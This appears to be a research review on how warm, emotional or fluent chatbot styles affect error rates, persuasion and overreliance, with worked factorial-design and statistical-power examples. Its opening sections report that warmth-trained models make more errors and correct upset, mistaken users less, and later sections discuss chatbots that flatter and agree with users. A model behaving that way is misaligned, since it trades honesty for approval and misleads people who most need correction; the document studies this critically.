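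Ibrahim and colleagues added personal statements to the questions to test how a user's emotions affected accuracy. Warm models made 6.8 points more errors than the original models without these statements, and 11.9 points more when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Warm models therefore seem less likely to correct people who are upset and mistaken, who may need correction most.

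The researchers suspect a conflict between kindness and honesty. People soften unwelcome truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and a model that learns to write like a caring friend may pick up the same habit. The findings on sadness and false beliefs fit this explanation, but the extra errors on trivia fit it less well, because a neutral factual question involves no one's feelings.

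Several checks suggest that warmth caused most of the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone did not make the models much worse.

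Simply instructing the same two models to be warm also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent. This helps explain why Yazan and colleagues had their warm chatbot rewrite finished answers. If it had answered the questions itself, it might have made different mistakes, and the experiment would have mixed the effect of tone with the effect of accuracy.

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Developers can train a model for accuracy and warmth together, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not try. Their results show that warmth training can reduce accuracy, but not that every warm chatbot is less accurate than a neutral one.

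When a warmer tone both increases a chatbot's errors and makes people more likely to accept them, the two effects multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20% of someone's questions wrong and the person accepts 40% of those wrong answers. They then accept a wrong answer on 8% of all questions. If a warmer version gets 27% wrong, in line with the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and the person accepts 50% of its wrong answers, in line with the rough ten-point estimate from Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the share rises to 13.5%. The extra errors alone would have raised it to 10.8%, and the more persuasive tone alone to 10%. The estimate for tone is much less certain than the one for errors, but even a user unaffected by tone would accept more wrong answers from the warmer version.

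## How a factorial experiment separates emotion from wording

Suppose 66% of people follow an emotional, fluent piece of advice, while 50% follow a neutral, terse one that recommends the same thing. The 16 extra percentage points could come from the emotion, the fluency or both. Recruiting more people would make the figure more precise but wouldn't show which, because the two features always change together. A factorial experiment tests every combination of the features, which here means four versions of the advice. Researchers call this a 2 × 2 design.

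### Polishing a text also changes its emotional content

Experimenters often have a language model write their texts, but models tend to change several features at once. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after an expert gave feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

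The researchers measured emotional language by counting words that a standard dictionary links to particular emotions. In general revisions, the models raised the density of positive words by 37–54% and of negative words by 24–38%. The students' revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. The paper's introduction describes the models' increase as a rough doubling, but these figures show a smaller increase.

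The models also used 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns. Their revisions contained more emotional words but sounded more analytical, and they often removed anecdotes and first-person remarks. Asking a model for a more fluent version could therefore strengthen a text's emotional content in one way and weaken it in another. Whether emotional content increases or decreases also depends on the text, since the rewritten personal posts in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment lost emotional content.

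A small part of the increase probably comes from the removal of other words. The models also cut determiners (words such as "the" and "this") by 25–50%. If pronouns and determiners make up a sixth of a text and half of them disappear, the density of all other words rises by about 9%. Counting words also ignores context, so "accident" can count as negative even in a sentence about preventing accidents. The texts were opinion essays, so the size of the change may differ for advice.

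### Three effects from four groups

The acceptance rates below are invented. Each is the share of people who might follow one version of a piece of advice if they were randomly assigned to see it.

| | Terse | Fluent | Effect of fluent wording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| Emotional | 52% | 66% | 14 |
| **Effect of emotion (points)** | 2 | 8 | |

The main effect of fluent wording is its average effect across neutral and emotional advice, (8 + 14) / 2 = 11 points. The main effect of emotion, averaged across terse and fluent advice, is (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points. The interaction is how much larger the effect of fluent wording is for emotional advice than for neutral advice, 14 − 8 = 6 points. It also equals how much larger the effect of emotion is for fluent advice than for terse advice, 8 − 2 = 6 points.

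The original comparison, between the emotional fluent version and the neutral terse one, gives 66 − 50 = 16 points. This is the sum of the two main effects, 11 + 5, and it always will be. To see why, we can write the whole table as one equation:

acceptance = 56.5 + 11f + 5e + 6fe

Here f is ½ for fluent wording and −½ for terse wording, while e is ½ for emotional content and −½ for neutral content. The interaction term is 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5 for the emotional fluent version and 6 × (−½) × (−½) = 1.5 for the neutral terse version, so it cancels when we subtract one version from the other. A bundled comparison therefore can't measure the interaction, and its result is consistent with any two main effects that add up to 16. For example, fluent wording might add 20 points and emotional content might subtract 4.

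Adding only a third group is not enough to separate the effects of emotion and wording. A researcher who adds the neutral fluent version would find that fluent wording and emotion each add eight points. One who instead adds the emotional terse version would find that emotion adds two points and fluent wording adds 14. The results differ, even for the same readers, because each design measures each feature in only one kind of text, and the features interact, so the effect of one depends on the other.

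Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose polish raises acceptance from 50% to 58% for one kind of advice and from 90% to 94% for another. Polish has half as much effect on the second kind in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 for the first kind and 1.7 for the second. So researchers who analyse odds, as Yazan and colleagues did, can report an interaction in the opposite direction from researchers who analyse percentages. Giving the four raw percentages lets readers check the interaction on both scales.

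### Why interactions need so many people

The standard error of an estimate measures how much it would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. When n people each make one decision and a share p of them accept the advice, the variance of that share (the square of its standard error) is p(1 − p) / n. The interaction adds and subtracts the shares from all four groups, so its variance is the sum of their variances. With 100 people in each group, that sum is about 0.0097, and its square root gives a standard error of about 9.8 percentage points.

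A main effect is the average of two differences, and the interaction is one difference minus the other. Both estimates use all 400 people, but the main effect's standard error is 4.9 points, half the interaction's, because averaging divides the sum by two. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Power is the chance that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. The table shows what this means for the invented acceptance rates.

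| Effect | True size (points) | Standard error with 100 people per group | Power with 100 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent wording | 11 | 4.9 | 61% | 160 |
| Emotion | 5 | 4.9 | 17% | 760 |
| Interaction | 6 | 9.8 | 9% | 2,100 |

An experiment with 400 people would probably detect the effect of polish but miss the effect of emotion and the interaction between the two. The researcher might then report, correctly, that wording matters, but also report, wrongly, that emotion doesn't and that the two don't interact. To be significant, the estimated interaction would have to be at least 19 points, more than three times the true interaction.

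Detecting the interaction reliably takes about 8,400 decisions. If each person answers eight questions, about 1,050 people could be enough, provided that eight decisions by one person are about as informative as one decision from each of eight people. By comparison, Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer eight questions each.

An interaction can be as easy to detect as the main effect. If polish raised reliance on emotional advice by 12 points and didn't change reliance on neutral advice, the main effect would be 6 points and the interaction 12. The interaction's standard error would also be twice as large, so the two would be equally easy to detect. Smaller interactions, in which polish raises reliance on both kinds of advice but somewhat more for one, take far more participants to detect than the main effect.

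Large factorial experiments are much cheaper when the readers are language models instead of people. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional pleas sway eight models' decisions about loans, grade appeals and the urgency of medical cases. The main experiment produced 16,564 valid responses for $5.35. Paying 8,400 people a dollar each would cost about 1,600 times as much.

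Even so, the interaction estimates in Chun and Elkins's work are imprecise. One follow-up experiment crossed two features of the instructions: whether the rules declared personal stories inadmissible, and whether the story appeared apart from the facts or among them. For each combination, they measured how much an emotional story changed the approval rate compared with a neutral passage.

| Rule against personal stories | Story apart from the facts | Story among the facts |
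|---|---|---|
| Present | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Removed | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

Removing the rule raised the influence of emotion by 0.9 points on average, and placing the story among the facts raised it by 2.3. The interaction was 2.7 − 1.9 = 0.8 points. Chun and Elkins call all three negligible. But the margin of error for the interaction is about seven points, judging from the margins for the four cells, despite more than 10,000 responses. Each cell is a difference between emotional and neutral text, so this is an interaction of three features, which is harder to measure than an interaction of two.

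### Adding right and wrong advice

The four invented percentages don't show whether style helps or harms people. Suppose they are averages over advice that is right half the time. The table gives two sets of invented results that both produce these averages.

| Version | Average | Helpful case: right advice | Helpful case: wrong advice | Harmful case: right advice | Harmful case: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
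| Neutral, terse | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Neutral, fluent | 58% | 76% | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| Emotional, terse | 52% | 64% | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Emotional, fluent | 66% | 92% | 40% | 60% | 72% |

In the helpful case, emotion and polish only lead people to follow right advice more often, and discrimination rises from 20 points in the first version to 52 in the last. In the harmful case, they only increase overreliance, and discrimination falls from 20 points to −12, so people end up following wrong advice more often than right advice. The averages alone do not distinguish the two cases.

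The experiment should also vary whether the advice is correct. This third factor gives eight groups instead of four. Testing only wrong advice would still measure overreliance, but not whether participants can tell correct advice from wrong advice. Participants might also notice that the advisor was always wrong and stop listening.

A change in discrimination is an interaction between style and correctness. In the harmful case, polish raises acceptance of wrong advice by 22 points on average and doesn't change acceptance of right advice, so it lowers discrimination by 22 points. An effect that large is easy to detect, but detecting a six-point change would again take about 8,400 decisions, or 1,050 for each of the eight groups. A change in that effect caused by emotion would be an interaction of all three factors, and detecting a six-point interaction of this kind would take roughly 34,000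 decisions.

Researchers should also write both right and wrong advice for every question and randomly assign which version each participant sees. Otherwise, an apparent effect of correctness may come from some questions having more believable answers. Zhang and colleagues' experiment had this problem because truth varied with topic.

### Keeping length the same

A factorial design separates only the features that the experimenter has crossed. If fluent texts are also longer, the main effect of fluent wording includes any effect of length.

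One remedy is to give all versions about the same number of words. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested whether videos about language models affect how much people rely on them. Its 604 participants saw prepared answers of about 100 words in a similar style, so neither length nor wording could explain a difference between people who had watched different videos.

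Passages are harder to match when their wording is itself being tested. Chun and Elkins tried to match their emotional pleas, which they wrote at three levels of intensity, each in both eloquent prose and clipped fragments. Each emotional passage had a neutral counterpart on an unrelated topic, such as the weather. According to the paper, the neutral passages are within 10% of the length of the emotional ones, and the eloquent and clipped versions are also within 10% of each other in length.

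The paper's sample passages fall well short of this standard. The word counts are as follows.

| | Emotional | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Eloquent | 90 words | 64 words |
| Clipped | 27 words | 23 words |

The eloquent emotional passage is more than three times as long as the clipped one and 41% longer than its neutral counterpart. With texts like these, an experimenter could mistake an effect of length for an effect of emotion or polish. Publishing the word count of every text would let readers check whether length differs between conditions.

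Terse wording is short by definition, so a terse text can't match a fluent one in length and stay terse. To isolate the effect of polish, an experimenter could add a choppy version that makes the same points in the same number of words as the fluent text, but without the connecting words. Comparing the fluent and choppy versions gives the effect of polish at a fixed length, while comparing the choppy and terse versions mostly gives the effect of length. A developer who only wants to know whether a chatbot should write tersely or fluently may not need to separate the two effects, because users would get the polish and the length together.

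### Keeping the evidence the same

An emotional story can also add a reason to follow the advice, as the irreplaceable photographs did in the backup example. Chun and Elkins avoid this problem by using decisions with strict rules. In one case, a lender must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant has 672. A story about losing her home doesn't change the score, so any effect it has on the decision must be a mistake. They also added immigration cases but left out rules with many exceptions, because a moving story could be legally relevant under those rules.

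Most questions that people ask chatbots don't have such strict rules, so the neutral version of the advice should contain the same facts as the emotional one, in plain words. Separate readers can then list the reasons they find in each version and rate their strength. An unrelated neutral passage adds no evidence, but it is a poorer comparison because it differs from the emotional version in relevance as well as emotion. People would also find a paragraph about the weather odd in medical advice.

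It also helps to include a version with better evidence and no added emotion. When Chun and Elkins raised the applicant's credit score to 700, the models should have approved the loan. Across all such changes to the facts, the models made the right decision 82.2% of the time. Emotional stories changed the approval rate by only −0.1 points on average. Because the models could change their decisions in response to new facts, the lack of an effect from emotion is more informative. But these results don't show that emotion would have as little effect on people, and Chun and Elkins call a study with people on the same cases the most important next step.

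### Keeping the tone and confidence the same

Polishing a text can change how confident it sounds and what it claims. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When Abdulhai and colleagues told Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it removed "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. If an experiment used such a text as its "fluent" version, it would be hard to tell whether readers were responding to the fluency or to the changes in confidence and meaning.

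Experimenters can guard against this by listing every claim, number and hedge before they write the four versions, then having someone else check each version against the list. That person can also look for friendly or caring phrases that appear in only one version. If a model does the writing, it should rewrite all four versions, including the neutral and terse ones. Otherwise the effect of rewriting gets mixed up with the effect of emotion, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

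### Checking what readers notice

A manipulation check tests whether readers perceive the difference the experimenter tried to create. Oleksa's warm chatbot failed one, so its lack of a clear effect on reliance is hard to interpret. Chun and Elkins did not have people rate the emotional impact of their stories, so reusing the texts with human readers would raise a similar doubt.

The best remedy is to test the texts on a separate group of readers before the main experiment and rewrite the ones that fail. These readers should rate how emotional, easy to read, warm, confident and long each text seems. Emotional and neutral versions should differ clearly in emotion and hardly at all in the other ratings.

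A non-significant result is not enough to show that two texts hardly differ, because a small test can miss a large difference. A better method is to decide beforehand what range of differences counts as negligible, and then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that range. Chun and Elkins did this for the models' decisions, with a range of three percentage points in either direction.

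Some researchers instead drop participants who don't notice the manipulation, but this can introduce a new confound. People who notice that a text is sad may be more attentive or more easily moved than those who don't. If the experimenter keeps only these people in the emotional group but everyone in the neutral group, the two groups are no longer comparable.

### Using enough texts

An experimenter might write one piece of advice in four versions and show it to 10,000 people. The result would be precise, but it would apply only to that piece of advice. The fluent version might contain an unusually good phrase, or the advice might be about a subject on which people are easily swayed.

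Psychologists treat participants as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger population to which they want to generalise. Yet they often analyse their data as if the texts used in the experiment were the only ones of interest. Herbert Clark criticised this habit in language research in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, cite Clark and explain that the same mistake occurs with photographs of faces and with therapists in clinical trials. They think it causes many failures to replicate psychological findings.

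The mistake makes chance findings look significant. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times what it should be. With the usual 5% threshold, at least half of such experiments would report an effect that doesn't exist.

Adding participants doesn't solve this. Suppose polish raises acceptance by 11 points on average, but this effect varies between pieces of advice with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four pieces of advice, the average has a standard error of 10 / √4 = 5 points, even if millions of people take part. A proper analysis would have power of only about one-third. With 20 pieces of advice, the standard error could fall to 2.2 points and the power could exceed 99%. Such a ceiling on power is typical when every participant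 sees the same set of texts, as *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows.

To generalise to new people and new texts, researchers can use a mixed model, the solution that Judd and colleagues had already proposed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). For the effect of polish, a simplified version is:

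response = b₀ + b₁f + (p₀ + p₁f) + (t₀ + t₁f) + error

As before, f is ½ for fluent and −½ for terse wording. The average response is b₀, and the average effect of fluent wording is b₁. People differ in how readily they follow advice (p₀) and how strongly they respond to fluent wording (p₁). Pieces of advice differ in how convincing they are (t₀) and how much they gain from fluent wording (t₁).

The analysis has to include p₁ and t₁ when people and pieces of advice appear in both styles. Researchers often include only p₀ and t₀, which allows for some readers being more credulous and some advice more convincing, but assumes that polish has the same effect on every reader and every piece of advice. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that leaving out p₁ and t₁ can produce "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives.

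Writing every piece of advice in all four versions also makes the comparison more precise. Advice to see a doctor may be more convincing than advice to change banks, but this difference cancels out if both appear in every version. Pieces of advice still vary in how much they gain from fluent wording or emotional framing, and averaging out that variation requires more pieces of advice.

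## What experiments that vary two features at once have found

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that independently varies the emotional content and fluency of a language model's advice and measures whether people follow it. One may exist in a journal that the search didn't cover. Chun and Elkins independently varied these two features, but gave their texts only to language models.

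Some experiments with people have varied both style and another factor. Marusich and colleagues tested each style of explanation on two tasks, but they first sought the strongest possible effects and left finer distinctions between features of style to later work. Separating those features is difficult partly because adding emotion can make the prose worse. When Chen and colleagues had models make arguments more emotional, versions with an added scene or anecdote generally scored lower for coherence than versions with loaded words.

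The closest experiments vary both a warm or friendly manner and a second feature other than wording. They show whether the effect of a friendly manner depends on that second feature, but they can't show how emotional content and fluency combine.

### Warm tone and references to the user's background

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested how well an AI assistant could turn people against expert advice. They had 407 people in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, a fictional city that faces worsening floods. Experts had assessed a planned flood barrier and recommended a budget that set money aside for its risks, leaving less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

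Participants then asked questions of an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had written the counterarguments in advance and used the same ones for everyone. Each answer had one sentence, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

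The warm assistant added emojis and praise such as "Great question". The tailored assistant mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field. Each participant had an assistant that was warm, tailored, both or neither. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell and how many of those who first approved the budget later rejected it.

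| Assistant | Fall in confidence (95% confidence interval) | Switched from approval to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points (6.7 to 16.3) | 60.3% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points (−0.2 to 9.0) | 54.2% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points (−0.6 to 8.6) | 57.5% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points (3.5 to 12.9) | 56.4% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for participants' personality and experience with AI, confidence fell 7.7 points less with warmth alone than with the plain assistant (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), and 7.6 points less with tailoring alone (1.0 to 14.2). With both features, it fell 3.6 points less than with the plain assistant, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .285).

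The interaction between warmth and tailoring was 11.7 points (2.3 to 21.1; p = .014), but it doesn't show in the average effects. Warmth lowered persuasion by only 1.9 points on average across tailored and untailored assistants, and tailoring lowered it by 1.7 across warm and neutral ones. Neither average effect was significant. A study comparing only the plain assistant with the warm, tailored one would also have missed the effect of each feature alone.

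The interaction needs replication. If its true size were 11.7 points, an experiment like this would detect it only about two-thirds of the time, so the estimate may well be too high. All participants also discussed the same flood barrier, and emojis may seem more out of place in that discussion than in advice about a birthday party.

### Why the plain assistant might have done best

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but did not test them. A neutral assistant may seem cold but competent, which could help when people want an accurate judgement. Emojis may make a source seem less competent in a formal setting. The analogies may have diluted the arguments, because they added about 21 words per answer but no information about the budget.

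Tailoring added just as many words to the warm assistant's messages without making them less persuasive, so dilution can't explain the interaction. Perhaps personal remarks seem odd from a neutral assistant but suit a warm one. Participants did rate the neutral assistant as somewhat warmer when it mentioned their background (an average of 4.73 out of 7, compared with 4.24).

The experiment also gives some indirect evidence about easy prose. The researchers measured Flesch reading ease, a score based on word and sentence length that is higher for easier text. The plain assistant's answers scored 26, the warm ones 34, the tailored ones 40, and those that were both warm and tailored 44. The plain answers were the hardest to read and also the most persuasive. Similarly, readers of the unlabelled British legal advice preferred the answers that were harder to read.

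Yazan and colleagues did not vary reading ease separately from warmth and tailoring. Within each of the four groups, they found no significant link between how easy the answers were to read and how much people's confidence changed. When they adjusted for reading ease, the effects of warmth alone and tailoring alone shrank and were no longer significant, while the interaction between them remained. This adjustment can't establish what caused the effects, because the features that changed the tone also changed the reading ease.

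### Did the decisions respond differently?

After talking to the assistant, 57% of the 291 people who had first approved the budget rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it. The differences between the four assistants were well within what chance could produce. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth and tailoring changed people's confidence in the experts without detectably changing their decisions.

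The experiment measured decisions less precisely than confidence, so this doesn't show that decisions are less sensitive to style. The 7.7-point effect of warmth alone on confidence is about a third of a standard deviation. An effect of the same relative size on decisions would lower the switching rate by roughly 12 or 13 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 16 points for comparing two groups. The margin is that wide because only around 70 people in each group had approved the budget at first. Switching was about 3 points lower for warmth alone and 6 points lower for tailoring alone, which is consistent with the direction of the differences in confidence.

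The 57% may also overstate the assistant's influence, because some people might have changed their minds anyway, and no group reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant. The researchers write that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but everyone read the experts' view first and heard the assistant last, and each of the assistant's answers invited them to reconsider. A fairer comparison would have some people hear from the assistant before the experts.

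Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so the experiment can't measure overreliance. But it is another case where trust and reliance differed. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's honesty and integrity less, but were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. They may have thought the arguments were good even though they had a low opinion of the assistant.

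### Warmth compared with competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, mostly young adults, chat with nine versions of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. The versions covered every combination of minimal, medium and maximal warmth and competence. Each person discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated their trust in each version from 1 to 7.

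Another 57 people did the same with versions that independently varied emotional empathy (sharing feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the user's view). The table shows how much higher trust was than in the minimal versions.

| Feature | Medium level | Maximal level |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 points | 2.31 points |
| Warmth | 0.54 points | 0.60 points |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.53 points | 0.50 points |
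| Emotional empathy | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Competence had almost four times as much effect on trust as warmth. Nearly all of the benefit of warmth came from raising it above the minimal level, so a moderately friendly chatbot may gain little from being friendlier. Emotional empathy made the chatbot seem more human-like but not more trustworthy. People also found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed personal topics with it, but the topic had no detectable effect on trust.

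The competence result is weak evidence about the effect of style, because the instructions probably changed the quality of the answers. Participants rated the maximally competent versions 3.02 points more useful than the minimally competent ones, which is larger than the difference in trust. Kadambi and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. People may have trusted the less competent versions less because their answers were worse.

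The instruction to show cognitive empathy has a similar problem. It raised ratings of cognitive empathy by at most 0.31 points, less than the 0.46 points added by the instruction to show emotional empathy, but it raised ratings of competence by up to 0.80 points. The extra trust could therefore come mostly from better answers rather than from feeling understood. People also rated the competent versions up to 1.1 points warmer than the incompetent ones, perhaps because they find a helpful chatbot friendly. Varying two instructions independently doesn't guarantee that readers perceive two separate features.

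The researchers found no significant interaction on trust, either between warmth and competence (p = .900) or between the two kinds of empathy (p = .944). They had calculated that the study needed 104 people, but each half of the study had just over 50% of that number. By a rough calculation from the reported standard errors, the half on warmth and competence had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about one point, which is larger than the effect of warmth itself. If warmth added 0.9 points of trust in a competent chatbot and only 0.3 in an incompetent one, this experiment would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

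Even the small p-values for the average effects may be too low, because the analysis assumed that warmth affected everyone equally. More importantly, the study measured trust with a single question about the chatbot. Participants made no decisions based on its answers, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice.

### Praise and agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) came closest to separating tone from content. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In their experiment, 224 American adults discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

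The researchers varied the chatbot's content and tone. One chatbot adopted the user's opinion, telling supporters only about benefits and sceptics only about risks, while another presented both sides. Each had two versions, one that praised the user with phrases like "That's an excellent point!" and one that avoided praise and emotion. Comparing the four combinations shows whether praise has a different effect when the chatbot agrees with the user. The table gives average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how authentic the chatbot seemed.

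| | Gave both sides | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem 0.38 points more authentic and the praising one 0.48 points less authentic, an interaction of 0.86 points (p = .033). Judging from the reported standard errors, neither difference would be significant alone. With 224 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 1.1 points, so this result, like the flood-barrier one, may overstate the true effect.

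The participants' comments make the pattern plausible. Of those who talked to the chatbot that praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism about it, including one who compared it to a "yes man". A man who used the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed because he was making good points. Flattery may make people suspicious of agreement that they would otherwise take as a sign that their reasoning was good.

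The evidence about trust is less direct. People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, and Sun and Wang infer from a statistical model that the interaction affected trust through authenticity. But participants rated both in the same questionnaire, and trusting the chatbot may have led them to rate it as more authentic. The abstract's claim that praise combined with agreement reduced trust is stronger than this evidence supports.

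Agreement also lowered resistance, which the researchers measured by combining ratings of irritation with questions about whether participants had looked for flaws in the answers. Resistance averaged 2.09 when the chatbot agreed and 2.75 when it gave both sides (p = .004), while praise had no detectable effect. If people look for flaws less when a chatbot agrees with them, they should also miss more of its mistakes. This experiment couldn't test that because it included no planted errors and measured scrutiny only through self-reports.

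Opinions about self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who began with a positive or negative opinion, 72.9% kept or strengthened it after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them in a neutral tone, and 67.9% did after talking to one that agreed and praised them. With chatbots that gave both sides, the shares were 57.1% for the neutral version and 60.4% for the praising one. The groups were small enough that chance could explain these differences, and opinions changed no more on average with the agreeing chatbots than with those that gave both sides.

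The design separates the chatbot's manner from its position better than it separates praise from wording. Sun and Wang told the praising chatbot to use clear, conversational language and the neutral one to be concise, structured and professional, so, as they acknowledge, neutrality and formality changed together. It is also unclear how strongly participants noticed the praise. Participants rated the praising chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81 for warmth and compliments, with a reported p-value of .012. The reported standard errors imply a p-value of about .30 for that difference, so the figures are inconsistent.

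### Supportive and precise advice at different levels of risk

*How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su's student thesis at the University of Washington, tested whether the effect of style depends on risk. In an online experiment, 227 American adults read about a woman named Anna who asks a chatbot either how to protect her Google account or whether to change her habits as other bus passengers start or stop wearing masks. The risk in the story was either high or low, and the chatbot's style was either precise or supportive. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and how likely they would be to follow its advice if they were Anna.

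Crossing style with risk can show whether style matters more when the risk is high, but not which part of the style matters. In the account scenario, the precise reply is a 47-word numbered list. The supportive reply sympathises with Anna, asks about her worries, and gives similar steps in 225 words of full, connected sentences. It is warmer, more fluent and longer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these three features.

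Precise advice can still be hard to read. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) treats structure and fluency as separate qualities. It gives the example of technical manuals, which follow a logical order but often use repetitive, list-like phrasing. Su's precise reply is also orderly but not fluent.

The supportive replies raised affective trust, the feeling that the chatbot cares, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = .044). They lowered cognitive trust, the belief that it is competent and reliable, by 0.26 points, but not quite significantly (p = .079). Despite the large differences in the text, participants rated the supportive replies only slightly more supportive than the precise ones (5.69 vs. 5.36, p = .054).

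Su found no significant interaction between style and risk for cognitive trust (p = .138) or affective trust (p = .170). However, an interaction would have to be about 0.8 points for cognitive trust and 1.0 for affective trust, roughly three times the effects of style, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Risk was also confounded with age, because Anna is in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk stories and a college student in the low-risk ones. Readers may have responded to her age as well as to the danger.

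Cognitive trust predicted whether people said they would follow the advice better than affective trust did. Each additional point of cognitive trust went with an intention about 0.63 points higher, compared with 0.08 points for affective trust. Affective trust predicted intentions only when the risk was low, which suggests that people value a caring manner less when more is at stake. But these are correlations, and the measure of cognitive trust included whether people could rely on the AI for guidance, which is close to whether they would follow its advice.

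The thesis measured intentions for an imagined person, and all the advice was sensible. The average intention was 5.62 out of 7, which left little room for a better style to raise it. Su recommends that future researchers vary supportiveness and preciseness independently instead of treating them as opposites. Such an experiment would come closer to separating the effects of warm tone and wording if it also matched the length of the replies and gave some people wrong advice.

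### Comparing the designs

The last column of the table gives the smallest interaction each experiment could detect with 80% power, estimated from its reported results. The figures for Kadambi and colleagues are for the comparison between the minimal and maximal versions.

| Experiment | Features crossed | What it measured | Wrong advice | Interaction found | Detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
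| Yazan and colleagues | Warm tone and references to the user's background | Confidence in experts and stated decisions | No correct answer | On confidence, not on decisions | 13 points out of 100 for confidence, 32 percentage points for decisions |
| Kadambi and colleagues, first half | Warmth and competence | Trust ratings | None planted | None on trust | 1.0 point on a 7-point scale |
| Kadambi and colleagues, second half | Emotional and cognitive empathy | Trust ratings | None planted | None on trust | 0.8 points on a 7-point scale |
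| Sun and Wang | Praise and agreement with the user | Ratings of authenticity and trust, and attitudes | None planted | On authenticity | 1.1 points on a 7-point scale for authenticity |
| Su (student thesis) | Supportive or precise style and level of risk | Trust ratings and intentions | None | None on trust | 0.8 points for cognitive trust and 1.0 for affective trust, on 7-point scales |

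## When style persuades and when it causes overreliance

None of the experiments that varied two features included deliberately wrong advice, so they can't show whether a more persuasive style leaves people better or worse off. Part of the answer follows from arithmetic, since a style that makes people follow a model more often tends to help those who know less than the model and harm those who know more.

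### How a stylistic pull changes accuracy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper. If the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of such disagreements in which the model is right. Now suppose that a warmer or more polished style makes people switch to the model's answer in a further share d of disagreements, whether or not the model is right. They gain dq by switching to right answers and lose d(1 − q) by giving up right answers of their own:

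change in accuracy = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

With d = 0.10, accuracy on the disagreements rises by 6 percentage points if q is 0.8 and falls by 2 points if q is 0.4. At q = 0.5, the gains and losses cancel out.

Discrimination doesn't change in any of these cases. For example, when people disagree with the advice, a style might raise how often they follow it from 60% to 70% when it is right and from 40% to 50% when it is wrong, which leaves the gap at 20 points. A style can therefore make people more accurate while increasing overreliance and leaving them no better at judging advice.

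The value of q depends on what the person knows as well as on the model's overall accuracy. On a two-option question, a person and a model who agree are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the questions on which they disagree. If the model answers a share m of all questions correctly and the person a share h, the pull changes the person's overall accuracy by d(m − h). With d = 0.10 and a model that is right 90% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time gains 3 percentage points, while a specialist who is right 95% of the time loses half a percentage point.

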